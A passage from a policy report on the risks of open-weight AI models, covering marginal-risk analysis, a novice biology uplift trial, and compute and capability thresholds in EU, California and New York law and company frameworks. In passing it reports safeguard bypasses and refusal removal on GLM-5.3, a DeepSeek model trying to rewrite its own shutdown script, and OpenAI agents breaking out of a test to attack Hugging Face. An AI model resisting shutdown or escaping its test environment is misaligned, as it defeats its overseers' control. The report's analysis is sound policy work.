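2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method can give opposite answers for the same model. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and had already caused harm.

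Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models increase the risk. People who cite the framework in favour of release sometimes forget that a lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small.

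How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which reports on a meeting at Columbia University, cites a policy brief that allows comparison with either closed models or older technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, 130 with the open models already available and 140 after a new release. The new model adds 40 attacks compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with existing open models. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 10 attacks, the number rises from 130 to 230.

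The latest baseline is right for a decision about a single model, since withholding that model won't remove the others. But a government setting a rule for all releases should consider their combined effect.

Comparisons with closed models need similar care. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, because people can get past its safeguards. Testers can measure how often they succeed. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated attacks, while the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, so independent confirmation would be valuable.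 If the result holds, equally capable models could add very different amounts of risk.

The answer can also change over time. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. Their conclusion also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026, Axios had reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm a model will eventually cause, because users may later retrain it or find ways around its safeguards. It also finds that most evaluations still lack systematic baselines.

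DeepSeek adopted a version of this reasoning in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company will compare models separately in each dangerous field, because a model can trail overall and still be worrying at one task. It will also switch off its online service's filters when it tests a candidate for download, which brings the test closer to what a user could get from the downloaded weights. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the best open and the best closed models in each field.

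### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Marginal risk concerns what people can do with a model, which benchmarks don't measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with complex laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to a baseline group that used the internet with AI tools blocked.

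The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The five tasks together modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

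The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

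Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the language-model group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group. Using pooled data from all five tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the data after seeing the low completion rates, so this estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

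Before the trial, leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting, but in the trial, access to models gave novices no clear advantage. One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The trial is good evidence against estimating uplift from biology scores without studying people.

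The trial is much weaker evidence that language models gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and a separate group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The findings are also limited to the models and users tested. Participants had access to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they can't explain the small effect. The trial can't show whether a newer model would help much more by giving correct DNA sequences, or whether novices would still fail because they can't handle the cells properly. It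 also didn't test trained biologists or systems with specialised biological tools.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. By spring 2026, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro had reached about the same general level as GPT-5, by CAISI's measure. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much such open models might help novices, but only if models with similar general scores give similar help in biology. The trial itself gives reason to doubt that kind of inference.

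### Capabilities too dangerous to release

Advocates of caution often begin with an absolute standard. They argue that a developer shouldn't publish a model with a skill that could help someone cause enough harm, however far the model trails the frontier. Safeguards can't make the release acceptable because users can remove them, and the developer can't take the model back if the decision proves wrong.

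*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early assessment of these dangers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it described how open models might help people spread disinformation, send targeted scam emails and attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favours caution, and Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, saying that open models carry "more risk by definition." Özcan and colleagues take a less sweeping position. They want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks, which could allow many releases but makes developers responsible for producing the evidence.

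The premise about safeguards has good support. CAISI accepts it for open models in general, and Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Filters on a hosted service can also hide how a model behaves without them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them. The test measured a propensity, but filters can hide a capability in the same way.

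The premise about danger is harder to establish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that much information about dangerous pathogens is already public, and that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. The biology trial partly supports them. One reply is that anyone assessing catastrophic risk has to consider the most capable likely users and future models, neither of which the trial tested. Özcan and colleagues add that a lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't prove safety.

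Because nobody can reverse an open release, a small chance of lasting harm can count heavily against it, even when a closed model is equally capable. To take invented numbers, suppose a model would bring benefits worth 4 units a year for five years but has a 5% chance of enabling harm worth 100 units a year over the same period. An open release would bring benefits of 20 and expected harm of 25, for a net loss of 5. If the developer of a closed model could detect the harm and withdraw the model after one year, the expected benefits would be 19.2 and the expected harm 5, for a net gain of 14.2.

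The example assumes that the harm from an open model lasts all five years. If defenders could stop it after the first year, the open release would have a net gain of 15, slightly better than the closed one, because people would keep using the model. The case against release is therefore strongest where defences are slow or impossible to build, and much weaker for an ordinary software flaw that developers can repair within weeks.

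Access to the machines that run a model can still be restricted after release, even though copies of the model are permanent. The largest open models need data-centre hardware, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers might arrange some monitoring with hosting companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right points. Neither measure would stop someone who already has suitable machines.

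Another objection is that withholding one model achieves little if someone else publishes a similar one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models pose special risks, but notes that most of the capable ones are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer alternatives a national priority. Webster (2026), however, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a Chinese government that promotes both open source and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them.

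Z.ai's decision in August 2026 to delay releasing a model's weights also counts against the idea that Chinese developers will publish everything immediately. A Concordia AI researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly delay a release of weights on safety grounds. The delay lasted two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to discover a dangerous skill, but it gives defenders little time to prepare for it.

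### Testing, defence and competition

Advocates of open release argue that it has benefits closed services can't fully provide, including independent testing. Besides the problem of withdrawn versions, Kapoor and colleagues note that some research needs access to the weights and that a closed developer's safeguards can make a study impossible. If the developer gave selected researchers private access, as critics might propose, it would still choose the researchers and set the terms. Open weights alone aren't enough for all research, since tracing a model's biases also requires its training data.

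In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j, cited by Cybernews, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Attackers can use the same models, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 is useful to both sides.

The question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. Defenders must deal with every exploitable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can search for flaws before anyone attacks. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024 that this favoured defenders, but the advantage depends on defenders having time, staff and good tools. A small hospital with no security team may gain nothing from a model that a criminal can use against it.

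The competition argument for open models concerns cost and control. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary also cites Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 assessment of the dangers, as saying that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This is consistent with her assessment, because the same release can spread both power and danger. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open ones.

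Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised hardware. Nvidia and Anthropic, the two leading voices in the American dispute, also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Those interests are a reason to check their evidence, but they don't justify dismissing their arguments.

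An open model can compete if it is good enough for a wide range of ordinary work, including after a user adapts it. Revolut's engineers, for example, don't need the best model. A defender needs a model that is good at specific security tasks compared with what attackers can use. A researcher studying the risks of frontier models needs an open model close enough to them in capability for the findings to apply.

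These needs conflict with the hope that open models' lag behind closed ones will give society time. A longer lag gives defenders inside programmes like Glasswing more warning, but leaves those outside with weaker tools. Someone who argues that open models are safe because they trail far behind closed ones, and also essential for defence because they nearly match them, has to say which skills each claim is about.

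### Opposite conclusions from one score

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the model's release lent credibility to both sides of the debate. This is possible because people can agree that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 56, and still disagree about the release.

| Argument | Reading that favours release | Reading that opposes release | Evidence that would help |
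|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Defenders had months to search for flaws with Mythos Preview | The head start ended too soon | The share of flaws that users have actually repaired |
| Added risk | Attackers already had GLM-5.2 and other tools | Few attackers could get a model this skilled without effective safeguards | How many attacks succeed only because of GLM-5.3 |
| Absolute danger | It failed in 88% of attempts | An attacker can keep trying and needs one success | Results against well-defended systems |
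| Defence | Organisations outside Glasswing now have a similar tool | Attackers have it too | Whether defenders or attackers gain more |

In another of Anthropic's tests, Kumari reports, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. This suggests that skilled attackers could produce some exploits very cheaply. It doesn't establish that a novice could do the same, because Anthropic's researchers knew which flaws to supply and how to judge the output. People worried about professional criminals will find the result alarming, but those worried about novices will want a trial like the one in biology.

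### What perfect measurement would leave unsettled

If testers could determine exactly what GLM-5.3 can do with any budget, tools and further training, they could settle whether it matches Mythos Preview and how much skill it loses when someone removes its refusals. They could also say which closed model first reached the same level in a given skill, which would end most disputes about how far open models lag behind closed ones in that skill.

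Even if people debating an open release knew exactly what the model could do, they still wouldn't know how quickly companies will repair their software, how many criminals will use the model, or whether another developer would have published something similar a month later. These are factual questions about people and institutions, so better evidence about them could narrow the disagreement, but more tests of the model would not.

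Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew those facts. Suppose all sides agreed that a release would save businesses $1 billion a year and raise the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Some people would accept the extra risk and others would refuse it, and neither group would have measured anything wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

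People who fear a few companies controlling a powerful technology may accept more misuse in exchange for wider access, while those who fear a single catastrophic attack may accept more concentration. People also disagree about who should make the decision. A developer that publishes weights makes this choice for everyone, including people who will never use the model and had no say in its release.

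## How laws and company policies define thresholds

Governments can pass laws that take some of that decision away from developers, and some developers have limited their own freedom by publishing safety policies. Either way, someone has to specify which models need extra precautions. A threshold does this by setting the level of a chosen quantity at which a duty or restriction begins.

### What a threshold can count

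| Quantity | Example | When it can be known | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training, from the developer's plan | Better methods, tools and extra computation in use |
| Capability | Can help a novice make a known biological weapon | After someone tests the model | Who would misuse it, and what defences exist |
| Estimated risk | A stated yearly chance of a stated harm | After experts forecast the model's effects | Dangers the forecasters didn't think of |
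| Company revenue | More than $500 million a year | From the company's accounts | Everything about the model |

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while training a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would take a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. They estimate that renting chips for a training run of that size would cost roughly $7 million, and that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $70 million. These estimates assume a low rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

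A threshold based on estimated risk would come closest to what people care about. For example, a rule might forbid the release of any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. But nobody can reliably calculate such a probability, and none of the laws below states one.

### The European presumption

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools that include benchmarks. The article uses computation as evidence of capability: a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

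The Act as adopted in 2024 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the figure of 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission changes it. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

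Article 51 treats open and closed models alike, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the developer puts it on the market. But the 2024 text exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Crossing the threshold therefore adds more duties for open-source developers than for closed ones, because they lose this exemption as well as taking on the new duties.

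Whether a model crosses the line can depend on what one counts. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for each training token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 3% below the European line. However, a recital in the Act's preamble suggests including computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14%. An extra 1% would leave V4 Pro below the line, and an extra 14% would put it above, at 1.1 × 10²⁵. The rule of thumb is too rough to settle a difference of 3% anyway.

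The Commission can change the computation threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full new legislative process. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

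### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 with a threshold ten times higher. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

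In both states, every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computation, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test.

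Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but not to whether its model is dangerous. A start-up that earns $400 million a year and trains a model that is highly skilled at hacking would have fewer duties than a larger company with a harmless frontier model. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

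| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Other criterion | Commission's judgement of capabilities or impact | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| How the line can move | The Commission amends it | A state department recommends changes every year, starting by January 2027 | A state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |

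Both state laws cover open-weight releases, because they define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. They also define "catastrophic risk" the same way, as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition gives numbers for severity but none for probability, so someone has to decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material.

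Neither law counts the risk from information that is already public, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles a marginal-risk test, except that the baseline excludes foundation models. A developer can use the exception by pointing to a textbook that contains the same information, but not by pointing to a rival's open-weight model.

### The case for computation as a first filter

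Heim and Koessler defend computation thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and an outside body can check it with help from the chip supplier, without seeing the model or its data. Cutting the computation to avoid a rule will generally make the model worse. Companies that can pay for expensive training runs can usually also afford the paperwork.

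Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting its training data, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these relationships is perfect. They therefore want the threshold only to select models for notification and testing. Tests of capability would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its risks whether or not it has done any harm.

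Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She objects that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Thresholds based on training computation also don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. The laws define the counting rules too loosely, so developers have room to manipulate the total.

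As evidence that small models can beat large ones, Hooker notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. But comparing parameters exaggerates how weak the relationship between computation and capability is, because training computation also depends on the amount of training data, and developers can train a small model on far more data. Hooker is right that better data and methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, and Heim and Koessler agree.

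Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which builds models and would be subject to such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. It compares computation thresholds with those for low birth weight and for collisions near airports, where good evidence links the measurement directly to harm. It also points out that a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained on biological sequence data. This reflected the fact that the same amount of computation can carry different risks in different fields.

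Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real challenges but misrepresents what the rules do. They are right that under the European law, crossing the threshold doesn't establish that a model is dangerous and mainly leads to closer scrutiny. This answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, since the result is an unnecessary evaluation. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that some models below the threshold are dangerous, because the threshold doesn't trigger an evaluation of those models.

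Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one set each year at a percentile of the models released, and combining several measures into a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify. A rule covering the top 5% of models would also cover that same share however many of the models were dangerous.

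A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because more models cross it over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. No deployed model had passed 10²⁶ when Hooker wrote in 2024. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better training methods favour lowering it, because less computation then produces the same capability, whereas cheaper chips favour raising it, because more small developers can reach it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends that governments be able to replace the measure as well as the number.

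### An older model above the line and a better one below it

Epoch AI's table of models includes a pair that shows what the European filter can miss.

| Model | Released | Estimated training computation | Epoch index (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126.0 (121.5 to 134.0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148.2 (145.1 to 154.6) |

GPT-4 took about 3.6 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, but Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the index. That gap is slightly larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

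The computation figures are estimates, and Epoch AI rates its confidence in both as "Likely", a step below "Confident". Either model could be on the wrong side of the threshold: Kimi K2.5 would cross it if its true figure were more than 1.7 times the estimate, and GPT-4 would fall below it if its true figure were less than half the estimate. Estimation error is less likely to explain the broader pattern, because Epoch AI also puts the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b at between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all three score far above GPT-4.

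The example shows that the automatic presumption wouldn't bring Kimi K2.5 to the Commission's attention, although the Commission could still designate the model, since it can designate models that use less computation. It isn't obvious that Kimi K2.5 should qualify. The definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced models, and Kimi K2.5 arguably didn't, because GPT-5.2 scored about 5.5 points more when Kimi K2.5 came out.

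Leaving out a model that trails the frontier may be acceptable if the aim is to watch the frontier, but it is a serious omission if the aim is to catch any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. A skill that was dangerous in 2023 doesn't become safe when a better model appears. The European law doesn't fully serve either aim, because it presumes capability from a fixed amount of computation but defines it relative to the best models.

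The American threshold is less likely to cover either model. It would also exclude GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, though Epoch AI calls the figure speculative.

### Company levels of capability

California and New York require large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk but let them choose the thresholds, so the wording comes from company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Most of these thresholds describe in words what a model could do or help someone do, although xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Microsoft argues that verbal thresholds are more flexible while the risks are still poorly understood.

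OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" if they create a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. A vector is roughly a route by which harm could occur. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

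Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is rated High for computer security if it removes the obstacles that stop attackers from working on a large scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. To be rated Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

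Benchmarks help testers apply these definitions, but some terms still require judgment. ExploitBench uses known flaws in browser software, while the Critical level concerns unknown flaws in many systems. Even after a perfect score, testers would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defence has to be.

The baseline in a threshold matters as much as words like "meaningful". A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Under either baseline, a new model can meet the threshold even if it helps no more than its predecessor, so the threshold doesn't measure marginal risk.

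Even a large experiment may not show whether a model's help is "meaningful". The biology trial with novices could neither confirm that it was nor rule it out, so a verdict based on the trial would depend on which side has the burden of proof.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic applied their levels in 2026

OpenAI has sometimes acted before it had proof that a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in computer security as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in computer security, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Two days later,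 the company began releasing the model with its most advanced security skills restricted.

In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, while in September it said the model had reached it. Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, so it makes sense for a company to take precautions as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. But a company that adopts this rule needs to say how much testing would be enough to rule that out. Otherwise it could declare almost any strong model Critical, or stop testing as soon as the results were reassuring.

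In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible if the help mainly concerns known kinds of weapons or falls short of what a novel weapon would require, so the decision depends heavily on the word "novel".

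An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, defined its CBRN thresholds differently. CBRN-3 covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. CBRN-4 covered the ability to "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, which could mean designing novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. If Anthropic had found that a model significantly uplifted well-resourced actors, it would have had to decide whether "significantly" amounted to "substantially". A company that rewrites its thresholds can change which of its findings matter, even if the model stays the same.

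The companies interpret these words themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm from which the company derives its levels. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. These rules can hold a company to what it has published, but they don't define how much uplift is significant.

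Companies can sign the European code of practice to show how they will meet the AI Act. According to METR, signatories must define levels of systemic risk in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached. The last requirement prevents a company from describing only dangers it has already accepted, but the company can still choose how far away the next level is.

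### Scores close to a line

A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation, but every score has a margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. Suppose that a rule imposed a duty at 45% and that the score's standard error was 4.5 points. The true value is what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On a normal approximation, and with no prior information, the chance that it exceeds 45 is

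1 − Φ((45 − 41.7) / 4.5) = 1 − Φ(0.73) ≈ 0.23,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A model that appears to be under the line would have roughly a 23% chance of being over it.

The rule-maker then has to decide whether it is worse to miss a model above the line or to regulate one below it. To keep the chance of missing a model above the line to 5%, the duty would have to apply from a score of about 37.6. If the regulator had to be 95% sure that a model was over the line, the duty would apply only from about 52.4. Between those scores, whether the duty applies depends on the burden of proof. A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability is in effect using the lower figure.

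More testing narrows this range slowly. Halving the standard error would cut the 23% to about 7%, but it takes about four times as many tasks. Prior information can matter even more. If earlier results suggested that models like this one score around 35, with a standard deviation of 5, the 23% would fall to about 3%. A regulator and a developer with different expectations could therefore draw different conclusions from the same score.

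Developers could abuse repeated testing. With the same standard error, a model whose true value is 50 has a 13% chance of scoring below 45 on any one test. A developer that could run five independent tests and choose which result to report would have about a 51% chance of getting that model exempted, even though its true value is clearly above the threshold. The standard error also doesn't account for poor elicitation, which usually lowers scores. If a better harness added five points, the original score of 41.7 would become 46.7, which is above the threshold.

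### What experts want from thresholds

Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked experts how thresholds should work (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, rating their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participants could skip any question, and only 116 finished the survey.

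| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be thresholds for estimated risk | 1.07 |
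| Computation should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be computation thresholds | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, but they were lukewarm about computation, which outsiders can check most easily. They strongly preferred capability thresholds, though they agreed that current tests make these hard to apply. Heim and Koessler propose using computation first and capability afterwards because of much the same trade-off, and the experts moderately supported using computation this way.

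Survey respondents disagreed most widely on a few statements, including one that open-weight models should have separate thresholds. Respondents from the private sector tended to disagree with it (−0.42), while everyone else tended to agree (0.52). The two groups split similarly over using computation to select systems for scrutiny, with averages of −0.17 and 0.79. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these comparisons involve few people.

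The sample was not random, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made them seem more desirable. The survey also came before most of the laws and decisions described here. Still, the arrangement respondents rejected most firmly was letting AI companies set thresholds alone. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08). California and New York have since written computation and revenue thresholds into law, but each large developer still decides which capabilities it will treat as dangerous.

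## What a shared vocabulary and shared tests would have to specify

A shared vocabulary would need a standard form for claims about capability, because outsiders can check developers' decisions about dangerous capabilities only if the developers state exactly what each model did and under what conditions. A government institute that says one model is eight months behind another should give its readers the same detail.

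### Twelve parts of a capability statement

A detail belongs in the form if changing it could change the result or what a reader may conclude from it. By that standard, a complete statement has twelve parts.

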